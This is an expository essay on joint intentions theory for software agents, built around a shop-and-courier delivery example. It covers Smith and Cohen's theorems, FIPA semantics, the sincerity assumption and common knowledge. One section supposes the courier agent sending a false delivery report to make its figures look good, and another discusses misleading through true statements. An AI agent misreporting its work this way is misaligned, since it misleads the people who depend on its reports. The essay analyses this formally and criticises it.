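When y confirms, it tells x that it is committed to the delivery for as long as x is. (The 1996 version puts an extra BMB around this content, which the 1998 version leaves out.) When y refuses, it tells x that it will never have that commitment. This is stronger than most everyday refusals. A courier that is busy today but would accept the same job tomorrow can't truthfully send this message.

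### From request to joint commitment

Theorem 3 is Smith and Cohen's main result about forming a team:

(MK x y [HAPPENED (REQ x y e a q);(CONFIRM y x e1 a q)]) ⊃ (JPG x y D R)

If x and y have common knowledge that x made the request and y confirmed it, they have a joint persistent goal that y deliver the parcel. Smith and Cohen's proof sketch lists the three conditions of the JPG without deriving them, but the derivation goes roughly as follows. If x and y are both sincere, they mutually believe that x has R and that y has the matching PWAG. An agent with a persistent goal believes that it hasn't achieved the goal yet, so they mutually believe ¬D. Both have D as a goal, and they mutually believe this too. Neither can drop the goal without taking on the goal of reporting why, so the weak mutual goal lasts until they mutually believe that D is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

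This derivation has a gap besides the missing persistence clause. A PWAG has four cases, and only case 1 includes the goal of getting the parcel delivered. Suppose that when y confirms, it privately believes the address doesn't exist and has the persistent goal of making that mutually believed. Then y is in case 3, and its confirmation is true. But y doesn't have delivery as a goal, so there is no mutual goal and no JPG. The theorem holds only if both agents are in case 1 when they speak, which is surely what Smith and Cohen meant.

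The new JPG is relative to R, x's commitment, whereas x's commitment was itself relative to q. y delivers the parcel because x wants it delivered, and needs no opinion about the customer. If the customer cancels, x must establish mutual belief with y that this has happened. Once they mutually believe that x no longer has R, y is also free of the commitment.

If y refuses, no team forms. Theorem 2 says that x then no longer has the persistent goal that y deliver the parcel:

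(HAPPENED [(REQ x y e a q);(REFUSE y x e1 a q)]) ⊃ ¬(PGOAL x D q)

x may still want the parcel to arrive and can ask another courier. Smith and Cohen's argument is that the refusal makes x's goal impossible. It does rule out φ, because φ includes y's commitment. But the theorem is about D alone, and y could still deliver the parcel for reasons of its own. Smith and colleagues themselves point out that nothing in a refusal prevents the agent from doing the action anyway. So the theorem needs a further assumption, that y won't deliver the parcel unless it is committed to x.

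### Why the report doesn't end the team

y now delivers the parcel. It believes D, so it no longer has the goal of delivering, and it has a persistent goal of making D mutually believed. x knows nothing yet and still has D as a goal. y sends its report, (ASSERT y x e3 D), and suppose x believes it.

Theorem 4 covers this moment. Neither agent now has the persistent goal that y deliver the parcel, because both believe that y has done it. But the team still exists. Agent y doesn't know whether x believed the report. For all y knows, the customer has called x to say that nothing came. So y still has the goal of making D mutually believed, and x has the same goal because it knows that y is unsure.

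x then acknowledges the report by asserting that it believes D. By Smith and Cohen's Theorem 1, common knowledge of a sincere assertion brings common knowledge that the speaker believed it. y's report therefore made it common knowledge that y believes D, and x's acknowledgement does the same for x's belief. Together these give (MB x y D). That is Theorem 5: the agents mutually believe that y has delivered the parcel, and the JPG is over.

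| After | x is committed to | y is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| x's request | R, and getting y to commit as well | nothing |
| y's confirmation | R, now part of a JPG | (PWAG y x D R), part of the same JPG |
| The delivery | still getting the parcel delivered | making D mutually believed |
| y's report, if x believes it | making D mutually believed | making D mutually believed |
| x's acknowledgement | nothing | nothing |

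As printed, Theorem 4 assumes too much for this argument to work. It assumes that x and y have common knowledge of the whole sequence, including the delivery itself and x's belief in it. They would then already mutually believe D, and x's acknowledgement would be redundant. The argument works if only the messages are common knowledge and y can't tell what x believes until x sends the acknowledgement.

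### Winograd and Flores's conversation for action

Many designers of agent systems diagrammed conversations with circles for states and arrows for speech acts. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had drawn one of the best-known diagrams, the "conversation for action", in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes The Coordinator, a communication tool based on the same view of language as action.

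The diagram has nine states, four of them final. A makes a request, and B can promise, reject the request or make a counteroffer. After a promise, B can renege or report that the work is done, and A can withdraw the request. After a report, A can accept it or dispute it, and a dispute returns the conversation to its state before the report.

Smith and Cohen complained that designers of such diagrams usually don't define the acts on the arrows or explain why some paths count as complete conversations. The explanation using PWAGs is that a conversation can end when neither party has a commitment left over from it. By Theorem 2, a rejection can end it without x also withdrawing the request. A promise can't end it, because by Theorem 3 there is now a JPG. A report can't either, but A's acceptance of the report can, by Theorem 5. While A disputes the report, there is no mutual belief that the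 work is done, so A and B can repeat the report and the dispute any number of times and remain a team.

Smith and Cohen build the counteroffer from two existing messages, a refusal followed by an assertion that the speaker would commit to a slightly different action if asked. For example, y refuses to deliver today but adds that it would commit to delivering tomorrow. x accepts by requesting delivery tomorrow, and a JPG exists at once because y has already said it would commit.

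Smith and Cohen conclude that the diagram has some correct arrows and some incorrect ones, and that it is missing others. One can't make that judgement from the diagram alone, because it doesn't include the reasons for its arrows.

Their analysis works less well for reneging. When B announces that it will never again have the goal of doing *a*, both parties treat the team as disbanded. But if B has only changed its mind, the definition of a JPG implies that there was never a team to disband. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) avoids this problem by representing commitments at each stage and updating them with the agents' actions. In its example, three friends are jointly committed to going to a party, and one decides, without telling the others, not to go. After the update, the other two are still jointly committed to going, while the third is committed only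 to staying away. The logic can classify this as a violation because the model from before the update still contains the three-way commitment.

### What the analysis changed in KAoS

KAoS, the agent system that Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed, uses similar diagrams, called conversation policies. Two years after the first paper, Smith and colleagues examined two of these policies, one for informing and one for offering.

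The Inform policy passed the test of whether its endings are properly final. In this policy, x informs y of something, and y either acknowledges the message or stays silent. With either ending, if y hears and understands the message, x has achieved the minimum result of its attempt and has no commitment left, whether or not y believes the message.

Smith and colleagues define an acknowledgement as one agent informing another that it believes the other believes p. This is too weak for the last step of the parcel exchange. If x acknowledged the delivery report this way, y would learn that x thinks the report is sincere, but not whether x thinks the parcel arrived. The team would not dissolve until x said that it believed D.

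The Offer policy was ambiguous. After x makes an offer, y can acknowledge it, decline it or stay silent. If an acknowledgement means only "I heard you", then x should go ahead unless y declines. This arrangement is fragile, as when a bystander opens a door for someone carrying packages. KAoS implemented a different reading, in which y has to accept the offer and silence past a set time counts as declining it. Smith and colleagues rewrote the policy to make this reading explicit. Agents that receive a flood of junk offers can then ignore them, and the agent making an offer never waits indefinitely, whereas a requester in the 1996 theory can if nobody replies.

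The revised policy starts with a new message, the standing offer. In the parcel example, y tells x, "If you inform me that you have a PWAG that I deliver your parcel, I will have a PWAG to deliver it, relative to yours." y takes on no commitment until x responds. Smith and colleagues prove that a standing offer, an acceptance and a confirmation together create a JPG. But their new diagram has no arrow for the confirmation, and they describe the team as formed once the other agent accepts. A counteroffer has the same conditional form as a standing offer, and in 1996 acceptance alone was enough to form a team.

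The confirmation is there because y's vans may fill up between the offer and the acceptance. Nothing obliges y to announce that its offer has lapsed, so x can't be sure when it accepts that y will deliver. Smith and colleagues consider this realistic, since offers between people also lapse. If x accepts a lapsed offer, y's PWAG still takes effect, in case 3, and y has to tell x that it can't deliver. With a request, by contrast, x is bound from the first message, and y knows that its answer will settle the matter.

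Smith and colleagues also proved that x's acceptance of a standing offer amounts to a request. x only informs y of a commitment, but because y has promised to act on that information, the message meets the definition of REQUEST. People do the same when they tell a courier, "I need this parcel across town by five." The theorem suggests that such indirect speech acts can occur in any agent language in which agents can tell each other about their own commitments, although researchers had assumed that artificial languages would be free of them.

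### A stronger request than the standard one

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) published a standard library of messages for agents. Each definition gives the conditions that must hold for the sender and the effect the sender intends. Before sending a request, x must believe that y is the one who would do the action, and must not believe that y already intends to do it. The intended effect is only that y does it. In FIPA's example of an agreement, which is similar to the parcel exchange, one agent asks another to deliver a box, and the other agrees but gives the job low priority.

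Suppose the customer cancels after y has agreed. Under Smith and Cohen's definition, x must try to establish mutual belief about the cancellation. Under FIPA's, x may send a *cancel* message, which "allows" an agent to tell another that it has dropped an intention, but x may also say nothing and let the van make an unnecessary trip. Smith and colleagues had already criticized FIPA's 1997 version for this weakness, since its conditions for a request likewise concerned only the requester's intentions. They thought such a request communicates its content well enough but is too weak a commitment to begin forming a team.

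FIPA's formal definition of agreeing likewise doesn't require the receiver, y, to report that an attempt failed, although FIPA has a *failure* message for doing so. *Request-when*, which asks for an action as soon as some condition becomes true, comes closer to imposing a duty to report. According to the accompanying text, a receiver that can no longer honour the commitment should send a refusal. The formula for *request-when* includes only the requester's intention, so a designer who worked from the formula would miss this.

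Refusals also differ. In FIPA's standard, an agent refuses by saying that the action isn't feasible for it and giving a reason. In Smith and Cohen's language, a refusal is only about the agent's commitment, so the agent can refuse for any reason, including a conflicting goal. A courier that could deliver the parcel but prefers a better-paid job can therefore refuse honestly in their language, but in FIPA's it can do so only if "feasible" is read broadly enough to include willingness.

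FIPA's weaker request is adequate for a query that y answers in milliseconds, because the agents have little time to change their minds. For a delivery that takes all afternoon, y has good reason to want the stronger request.

### Groups and working systems

All these definitions have one sender and one named receiver. If a shop instead posts the job on a notice board that any courier can read, it can't specify whose beliefs the message is meant to change, because it doesn't know who will see the notice. Kumar, Huber and colleagues (2000) found that KQML and FIPA's language either lacked a semantics for messages to groups or defined it poorly. In *Semantics of Agent Communication Languages for Group Interaction*, they give one that lets a sender address recipients it can't identify and treats a message to a single receiver as a message to a group with one member.

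Kumar, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *Towards a formalism for conversation protocols using joint intention theory*, then used group messages in an account of whole conversations. They define a family of protocols by a partially ordered set of landmarks, which are states that the agents must bring about. In the parcel example, the landmarks might be that a team exists, that the parcel has arrived, and that the members mutually believe it has arrived. The agents can use any messages that reach the landmarks in an allowed order, so the same family could include both a request with a confirmation and a standing offer with an acceptance.

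Smith and Cohen offered their formulas as a specification, and engineers wrote separate rules to satisfy it. Kumar and Cohen, in *STAPLE*, tied a programming language directly to joint intentions theory, which they say nobody had done before. STAPLE is declarative, so a programmer describes what should hold and leaves the steps to the system. The theory supplies the language's logical semantics. Kumar, Cohen and Huber (2002), in *Direct execution of team specifications in STAPLE*, had earlier presented the language as a way to run a team description as a program.

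Cohen has since returned to conversations between people and machines. In *Eva*, Cohen and Galescu (2023) describe a dialogue system that infers what its user is trying to do, looks for obstacles and plans its own speech acts to help overcome them. Eva has no script, and its dialogue engine is a planner, as in Cohen and Perrault's early work on utterances.

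## The sincerity assumption and its work in the proofs

In the parcel exchange, x can't observe y's beliefs or goals. It infers from y's confirmation that y is committed, and from y's report that y has delivered the parcel. Both inferences depend on what Smith and Cohen call sincerity, their Assumption 1. For all agents x and y, every event e and every proposition p:

(GOAL x [HAPPENS x e;(BEL y p)?]) ⊃ (GOAL x [HAPPENS x e;(KNOW y p)?])

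Under the sincerity assumption, if x aims to do e and to have y believe p afterwards, then x also aims to have y know p afterwards. In this logic, knowledge is true belief, so the second goal adds only that p is true.

### What sincerity excludes

Suppose y believes the parcel is still in its van, but wants x to believe it has arrived. By Assumption 1, y also aims for x to know it has arrived, so the parcel has arrived in every world y is aiming for. But those worlds must all be consistent with y's belief that the parcel is still in the van. No world can satisfy both conditions, so y can't have the goal of deceiving x.

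A sincere report can be false, as when y doesn't realize that its driver left the parcel at number 12 instead of number 21. Sincerity also doesn't oblige anyone to speak. Team members have to report what they learn because of their weak achievement goals, but outside a team y can keep its delivery times to itself. It can also refuse a request without giving a reason. The refusal must still be sincere, so y can't say it will never take the job when it is only holding out for a better price.

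The assumption also covers misleading by true statements. Suppose x asks where its parcel is, and y truthfully answers that the van left at nine. The parcel wasn't on board, but y hopes x will assume it was. A rule against asserting falsehoods would allow this answer, but Assumption 1 excludes it because p can be any proposition y wants x to believe, even one y never states. The event e needn't be a message, so the assumption also rules out y leaving an empty box on the customer's doorstep to fool a camera.

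Smith and Cohen say the assumption means that no agent wants another to believe something false, but their formula is stronger. Suppose y knows that x wrongly thinks the parcel has arrived, and decides to answer a ringing phone before correcting x. In every world y is aiming for, y answers the phone and x is still mistaken afterwards. This meets the condition in Assumption 1, although y has no wish to deceive anyone. The assumption then requires that the parcel has arrived in those worlds, which contradicts y's belief that it has not. Taken literally, the assumption implies that no agent ever expects another to still be mistaken after the first agent's next action.

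A driver in the convoy who finds out that the road is closed, and changes gear before signalling, would violate the sincerity assumption. The theory has weak achievement goals because agents make private discoveries of this kind. The violation arises because GOAL includes everything an agent expects as well as what it is trying to achieve. If the assumption applied only to beliefs that an agent is *attempting* to produce, it would fit Smith and Cohen's explanation and their proofs would still go through.

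### From an assertion to the speaker's belief

Theorem 1 uses sincerity to get from a message to the mind of its sender:

(MK x y (HAPPENED (ASSERT x y e p))) ⊃ (BEFORE e (BEL x p))

If x and y have common knowledge that x asserted p, then x believed p when it began to speak. The table gives the proof, where s stands for (BEFORE e (BEL x p)). Each line describes x when e begins.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
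|---|---|---|
| 1 | (GOAL x [HAPPENS x e;(BEL y s)?]) | An assertion is an attempt with this goal |
| 2 | (GOAL x [HAPPENS x e;(KNOW y s)?]) | Sincerity |
| 3 | (GOAL x [HAPPENS x e;s?]) | Whatever y knows is true |
| 4 | (GOAL x (BEL x p)) | If s holds after e, x believes p as e begins |
| 5 | (BEL x p) | Introspection, and goals consistent with beliefs |

(Line 1 follows the 1996 definition of an attempt, in which the speaker aims for the result as soon as e is over. The 1998 version allows the result to come later, and Assumption 1 would need a matching change.)

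Line 5 follows from line 4, even though wanting something doesn't normally make it true. Smith and Cohen write only that line 4 "entails" it, but the properties they need are in Cohen and Levesque's paper of June 1990. Suppose x doesn't believe p. By introspection, x believes that it doesn't believe p, so x doesn't believe p in any of its belief worlds, and therefore doesn't in any of its goal worlds. But according to line 4, x believes p in all its goal worlds. There is at least one goal world, so this is a contradiction, and x must believe p.

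This argument works only for propositions about x's own mind. Suppose y has lost contact with its driver and merely hopes that the parcel has arrived. It can aim for a future in which the parcel has arrived and x believes so. Assumption 1 allows this, since x would then know that the parcel had arrived. The definition of an assertion prevents y from asserting it, because the goal of an assertion is for x to believe that *y believes* the parcel has arrived. Since y knows by introspection that it doesn't believe the parcel has arrived, it can't sincerely have that goal.

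The conclusion, as Smith and Cohen state it, follows from the fact that x made the assertion, and none of the five lines depends on what y knows. They need common knowledge for a stronger result at the end of their proof, (MK x y s), which means that x's belief is itself common knowledge. This result requires that both agents can follow the derivation and that each can count on the other to follow it. They can because Smith and Cohen make sincerity an axiom of the logic. In Cohen and Levesque's 1985 system, agents believe every theorem, and whatever provably follows from a mutually believed proposition is also mutually believed.

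Smith and Cohen say the sincerity assumption implies that agents can be trusted and that they trust each other. The formula itself makes agents trustworthy, and they trust each other because it is an axiom. If x were sincere but y doubted it, x would believe what it asserted, but y couldn't infer that.

The theorem also shows only that x believed p. To conclude that x still believes it, Smith and Cohen assume that the message doesn't change the truth of its own content and that beliefs persist by default. "You haven't heard from me today" violates the first assumption, because sending it makes it false. Even with both assumptions, y learns only that x believes p. Establishing mutual belief in p between x and y requires further premises.

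### From a request to the requester's commitment

According to Proposition 3, an agent that makes a request has the commitment that the request expresses:

(HAPPENED (REQ x y e a q)) ⊃ (PWAG x y D q)

Smith and Cohen's proof sketch is two sentences long. It starts from the minimum result of a request, (BMB y x (PWAG x y φ)), in which φ combines the delivery with y's commitment to it. In full, the argument goes as follows:

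1. x intends its message to produce the minimum result, and an intention is a kind of goal, so x has that result as a goal.
2. If y takes something to be mutually believed, y believes it. So x aims for y to believe (PWAG x y φ).
3. By sincerity, x aims for y to know (PWAG x y φ).
4. What y knows is true, so x has this commitment in every world it is aiming for.
5. By introspection, x really has it.

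The last step is weaker than the corresponding step in Theorem 1. Introspection covers beliefs and goals, but a PWAG contains a persistent goal, which also requires x to *keep* the goal until it has a proper reason to drop it. Whether x will do so is a fact about the future, and x can be wrong about it. Suppose x orders a delivery at noon, expecting to stand by the order, and loses interest at two o'clock. Although x was sincere at noon, it never had a persistent goal, so it didn't have the commitment that Proposition 3 attributes to it.

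Cohen and Levesque dealt with a similar difficulty in June 1990, when they proved that someone who sincerely utters "I request you to open the door" has thereby made a request. The proof requires the speaker to know its own intention, and they argue that it does because agents know what they are about to do in the next instant and have no time to drop the intention before acting. This is reasonable for an intention to speak, but a commitment to have a parcel delivered has to last all afternoon. For commitments of that length, the proof must also assume that agents correctly predict their own persistence. The same applies to y's confirmation, since Smith and Cohen say its proof is analogous.

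A smaller gap is that x announces a commitment to φ in making the request, but the conclusion of Proposition 3 is that x is committed to D, the delivery alone. A persistent goal of achieving two things together doesn't imply a persistent goal of achieving one of them. If y refuses, for instance, x can drop the combined goal as impossible while still believing that y might deliver the parcel.

Eriksson's *Straight talk* (2009) describes a man called Michael who mistakenly believes that he likes cherries and says "Cherries, yummy". On the usual philosophical account, a speech act is sincere only if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses, so Michael isn't sincere. Eriksson thinks cases like this cast doubt on the usual account, and discusses an alternative on which speakers are sincere if they present themselves as they take themselves to be. Joint intentions theory rules out this kind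 of mistake about goals, because it assumes perfect introspection, so an agent that believes it has a goal does have it. But an agent can still be wrong about having a persistent goal. The shop that loses interest at two o'clock was wrong about this at noon, but it presented itself as it took itself to be, so it was sincere on the alternative account.

### A false delivery report

Now suppose sincerity doesn't hold for y. The request and the confirmation were honest, and x and y have a JPG for the delivery. At five o'clock the parcel is still in the van. Agent y plans to deliver it tomorrow but wants today's figures to look good, so it sends (ASSERT y x e3 D). This meets the definition of an assertion, because y wants x to believe that y believes D.

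x still takes y to be sincere. It follows the reasoning of Theorem 1 and concludes that y believes D. x also assumes that a courier knows which parcels it has delivered, so x comes to believe D itself, and acknowledges the report. The table compares what Smith and Cohen's theorems predict with what has happened.

| Predicted result | After the false report |
|---|---|
| y believed D when it sent the report (Theorem 1) | False |
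| x no longer has the goal that y deliver (Theorem 4) | True |
| y no longer has the goal that y deliver (Theorem 4) | False, since y plans to deliver tomorrow |
| x and y mutually believe D (Theorem 5) | False, since y doesn't believe D |
| The joint commitment is over (Theorem 5) | True |

Only the one-sided version of mutual belief, (BMB x y D), holds, because x wrongly believes that y believes D. Agent y correctly identifies everything x believes and lacks only the belief in D itself.

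x gives up the goal of getting the parcel delivered, so it stops checking on y and won't look for another courier. After the acknowledgement, x also gives up the goal of making D mutually believed, since it thinks they already mutually believe D. Each of these steps is proper under the theory, which lets an agent drop a goal that it *believes* it has achieved.

The lie releases y from its commitment, which is harder to accept. That commitment was relative to R, x's own commitment to the delivery. x now believes that the parcel has arrived and that both of them know it, so x no longer has R. y can work this out, and x expects y to. They therefore mutually believe that R is false, which is one of the three proper endings of a JPG. y can now abandon the delivery without violating its commitment. If the customer complains the next morning, the old commitment binds neither party, and x has to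 make a new request.

If y instead abandoned the parcel before it lied, then it neither had the goal of delivering it nor intended to report a failure, and by the definition of a JPG there was never a joint commitment. We cannot use the theory to say that y violated a joint commitment in either case.

In the case of the honest mistake, where y's driver left the parcel at number 12, x receives the same messages, forms the same beliefs and drops the same goals, and the customer again has no parcel. But this time y believes D too, so Theorem 5 holds and the team dissolves in genuine agreement. The sincerity assumption guarantees that when the members stop, they agree, whether or not they have achieved their goal.

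A false report leads x to drop its commitment too early, whereas a false confirmation leads x to keep it too long. If y confirms without intending to deliver, no JPG forms, but x believes one has. x therefore stays committed to the delivery, and if the customer cancels, x takes the trouble to notify a courier that was never going to come.

### Hearers who can doubt

Cohen and Levesque's earlier papers had given hearers some protection. In 1985, sincerity was a property that an agent could have with respect to one proposition and lack with respect to another:

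(SINCERE x p) = (GOAL x (BEL y p)) ⊃ (GOAL x (KNOW y p))

The sincerity assumption restricts when a hearer may interpret an imperative as a request. The hearer may do so only if it believes there is mutual belief that the speaker sincerely wants the hearer to commit to the act.

The sincerity condition stops the hearer from taking "Go jump in the lake" as a request when both parties know that the lake is freezing. The speaker knows by introspection that it doesn't want the hearer to jump, so it can't have the goal that the hearer know of such a wish. The sentence also isn't taken as a request if the hearer is wearing a best suit, or if there is no lake. Without a lake, nobody can adopt the goal of jumping in, so the speaker can't be aiming for the hearer to adopt it. Cohen and Levesque don't try to derive what the speaker does mean, which they think may depend more on factors such as tone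 of voice.

This account handles jokes well but doesn't help much with lies. The hearer detects the insincerity because both parties already know the fact that gives it away. A competent liar picks a subject the hearer has no such knowledge about, as y did with the contents of its van.

By June 1990 sincerity had become a default assumption. An observer who hears a declarative sentence concludes that the speaker believes it and wants the addressee to know this, unless the observer already believes that the speaker didn't want the addressee to know it. The rule applies separately at each level of belief about belief. Suppose y tells x that the parcel has been delivered, but x has caught y making false reports before. Then x doesn't conclude that y believes the report, and keeps the goal of getting the parcel delivered, but may still conclude that y thinks x was deceived.

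In the same paper Cohen and Levesque define lying as asserting something while believing it false. Their definition of an assertion allows for this. It requires the speaker to be committed to making it mutually believed that the speaker wants the hearer to *know* what it believes, and a liar can have that commitment too. They also use the definition to prove that nobody can lie by saying "I lie to you that the door is open". Once Assumption 1 is an axiom, no agent can lie at all, because by Theorem 1 a liar would have to believe both its assertion and the assertion's negation, and beliefs are consistent.

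The 1996 paper treats the sincerity assumption less flexibly than the other two, in large part because it was the first of the three to be about software agents forming teams.

### Why Smith and Cohen assume sincerity

Smith and Cohen don't argue for the sincerity assumption. They say in a footnote that one can model situations in which it doesn't hold, but they don't provide such a model. Reasons for it are easier to find in the conclusion of Levesque and colleagues' 1990 paper on joint action, where they discuss international treaties.

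Suppose two states sign a treaty to scrap their missiles, and both intend to comply. State A trusts B, but believes that B believes A is suspicious. A joint commitment requires mutual belief that both have the goal, so A must believe that B believes that A believes B has the goal. A doesn't believe this, so there is no joint commitment, although both governments are honest and neither suspects the other. Levesque and colleagues conclude that suspicion "at any level" has this effect, and that such a treaty, like the convoy without a joint commitment, won't be robust in difficult situations.

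A theory of teams therefore needs agents that are not only honest but also trust each other, believe that they are trusted, and so on without end. An axiom provides all of these levels at once. The default rule of June 1990 provides them only if nobody has doubts at any level, and one would have to establish this separately for every message. With the axiom, Smith and Cohen can treat a request, a confirmation and two reports in a few lines each.

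The proofs assume trust between agents, so they don't address how possible adversaries could build it, which Levesque and colleagues call perhaps the most delicate aspect of interaction between agents. The 1990 paper offers no criteria for avoiding deception. In the 1996 proofs, agents can recognize commitments from messages only because every message is assumed to be sincere. That assumption is reasonable for programs that one company has written to work together. But a shop and an independent courier may have reasons to lie to each other, and neither can check the other's beliefs directly.

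### Three conditions for a sincere message

Designers who want honest messages could use John Searle's condition instead of Smith and Cohen's. It is simpler, since an assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it. As Eriksson explains, Searle has a different condition for each kind of speech act, so a sincere request requires a wish and a sincere promise requires an intention. Smith and Cohen need only one condition because they define every message as an attempt to change what somebody believes.

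FIPA builds Searle's sincerity condition into its standard. Before agent i may *inform* agent j of a proposition, i must believe it and must not already think that j has an opinion on it. FIPA's formal model also lets any agent that observes a message conclude that the sender met such preconditions, so the receiver of an *inform* can conclude that the sender believes the content. Smith and Cohen have to prove this, whereas FIPA makes it a property of the model. The accompanying text is more cautious about whether the receiver also comes to believe the content, which depends on its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability.

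FIPA mentions that an agent might want to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, but puts such cases outside the scope of the standard. An agent that doesn't want to reveal something can send a *refuse* message. This doesn't always keep the information secret. If a shop's courier refuses to say whether it also works for a rival, the shop may infer that it does.

A stricter rule would let an agent send only what it is certain of. In the logics of this field, that rule is the same as letting an agent send only what it believes, because an agent believes p only if p holds in every world it considers possible. FIPA has a separate operator for an agent that thinks p is more likely than not but doesn't believe it. The two rules differ once a designer gives agents probabilities and has to decide how probable something must be before an agent "believes" it.

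| What y does | y must want x to know | y must believe what it sends | y must be certain of what it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a delivery that it knows didn't happen | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Says truthfully that the van left at nine, to mislead x | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaves an empty box to fool a camera | Excluded | Allowed, as y sends nothing | Allowed, as y sends nothing |
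| Reports a delivery that it considers 95 percent likely | Allowed if 95 percent counts as belief | Allowed if 95 percent counts as belief | Excluded |
| Reports a delivery that it is wrongly certain of | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Only Smith and Cohen's condition protects x against true but misleading statements, and a team needs that protection. If x infers from y's remark about the van that the parcel is on its way, x may stop looking for another courier, just as it would after a lie. But their condition is much harder to implement than Searle's, because it concerns what y wants x to end up believing, which depends on all the inferences y expects x to make. To implement Searle's condition, a programmer can have y look up each statement in its own database before sending it.

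Searle's condition also causes difficulties when agents pass messages on. Suppose a driver tells y's dispatch program that the parcel has arrived, and y is supposed to relay this to x. In the strong form of relaying that FIPA defines, y informs x that the parcel has arrived, so y must first believe it. In the weak form, y informs x only that the driver intends to tell x this, and y needs no view about the parcel. The weak form keeps y sincere whether or not the driver is, but x then has to decide whether to trust a driver it has never dealt with.

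The choice between belief and certainty affects how long a team lasts. Suppose y's tracking system is right about 95 percent of deliveries. If y reports whatever the system shows, about five reports in every hundred are false, and each false report makes x give up its goal too early. If y must be certain, it has to wait until a driver has checked each doorstep, and x stays committed to all hundred deliveries in the meantime. If y reported the probability instead, x would know how reliable the report is but would still have to decide whether 95 percent is enough, because the JPG can end in success only when x and y mutually believe that the parcel has arrived.

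## How a message produces mutual belief, and when it cannot

In the parcel exchange, the team lasts until the shop replies that it believes the courier's report. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents a mathematical model of teamwork that requires no such reply. In this model, as soon as one agent announces that the goal is achieved, the whole team mutually believes it.

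The model runs in steps. At each step every agent makes an observation, may send a message, reads the messages from the others, and then acts. Agents remember everything they have observed and received, and they all want the same outcomes. To get from one message to mutual belief, Pynadath and Tambe make three assumptions:

1. Every message reaches the other agents instantly and correctly.
2. An agent sends "goal achieved" only if it is certain that the goal has been achieved.
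3. The model, including the way messages work, is common knowledge in the team.

The second assumption is presented as the sincerity assumption of joint intentions theory, but it is stricter than Smith and Cohen's, which allows honest mistakes. In this model, an agent that is certain can't be mistaken, because it has a correct model of what it would observe in each state and is certain that the goal has been achieved only if its observations rule out every state in which it hasn't.

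### From one message to endless levels

Suppose the courier sends the shop "goal achieved" under these assumptions, and let D again mean that the courier has delivered the parcel. The beliefs build up as follows:

1. The courier believes D, because it sends the message only when it is certain.
2. The shop believes D, because it has received the message and knows that the courier is certain, and therefore right. So the shop also believes that the courier believes D.
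3. The courier believes that the shop believes D, because it knows that the message has arrived and that the shop can reason as in step 2.
4. The shop believes that the courier believes that the shop believes D, because it knows that the courier can reason as in step 3.

At each further step, one agent works out that the other can take the previous step. The agents can always continue because, under assumption 3, they have every level of belief about how messages work.

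*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a rule, called the induction rule, that replaces the endless list. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ" and Cφ for "φ is common knowledge in the group". If φ ⊃ E(φ ∧ ψ) holds at every moment of every possible course of events, then so does φ ⊃ Cψ. Let φ be "the courier has sent the message" and let ψ be D. Once φ is true, both agents know it, since the courier remembers sending the message and the shop received it instantly. Both also know D. By the rule, D is therefore common knowledge from the moment the courier sends the message.

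The same rule covers teams that need no message. Pynadath and Tambe point out that if every agent can see for itself that the goal is achieved, and the agents have common knowledge that they all can, then they mutually believe the goal is achieved as soon as it is.

A message can also matter when everyone already knows its content. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob are the only children in a group with mud on their foreheads. Each child can see everyone's forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which Alice and Bob already know, and then keeps asking whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. Before the announcement, Alice doesn't know that Bob knows there is a muddy child, because if she were clean, he would see no mud. After it, she can reason that if she were clean, Bob would say yes to the first question. He says no, so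 she says yes to the second question, and Bob does too by the same reasoning. If the father instead told each child privately, neither Alice nor Bob could work out that they were muddy.

### Taking the assumptions away

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last three rows, the report arrives, and only the agents' beliefs about its arrival change.

| Change | First belief to fail |
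|---|---|
| The courier sends the report on a guess, and the shop doesn't know this | The courier believes D |
| The shop thinks that the courier may be guessing | The shop believes D |
| The shop thinks that noise may have turned a different message into this one | The shop believes D |
| The courier thinks that the report may not have arrived | The courier believes that the shop believes D |
| The courier is sure that the report arrived, but the shop doesn't know that the courier is sure | The shop believes that the courier believes that the shop believes D |
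| The shop knows that the courier is sure, but the courier doesn't know that the shop knows | The courier believes that the shop believes that the courier believes that the shop believes D |

So a perfect network is not enough to produce mutual belief. Each agent must also believe that the network works, believe that the other believes this, and so on. Each extra level of belief about the network supports one extra level of belief about D, so mutual belief in D requires infinitely many levels.

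Even when every message is sure to arrive, uncertainty about when it arrives can prevent mutual belief. Halpern and Moses imagine two robots, R2 and D2, that both know every message between them arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. If R2 sends a message at time t, it can't be sure that D2 has it until t + ε. D2 can't tell whether the message was delayed. If R2 sent it at the moment it arrived, R2 won't be sure until ε seconds later, so D2 has to wait that long to be sure that R2 is sure. But the message may have arrived as late as t + ε, so R2 can't be sure that D2 has finished waiting until t + 2ε. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. Mutual belief requires infinitely many rounds, so the robots never reach it, however short the delay.

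Uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself, prevents common knowledge. If every message took exactly ε seconds, and the robots had common knowledge of this, a message sent at time t would become common knowledge at t + ε. It would also become common knowledge then if the robots shared a clock and R2 wrote the sending time into the message. Pynadath and Tambe could therefore have allowed slow messages, as long as the agents had common knowledge of the exact delay.

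### Why an axiom is mutually believed

Pynadath and Tambe state separately that their model is common knowledge. In a logical model, this follows for any assumption that holds throughout.

Halpern and Moses represent a system as the set of all its possible courses of events. An agent knows φ if φ is true at every moment, in every course of events, that the agent can't distinguish from the present one. If φ is true everywhere in the system, it is true at all of those moments, so the agent knows φ. The same argument works for every agent at every moment, so "everyone knows φ" is also true everywhere in the system. Repeating the argument shows that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. Logicians call the step from "true everywhere" to "known everywhere" the rule of necessitation. It applies even to an agent that has no sensors or memory and can't tell any two moments apart.

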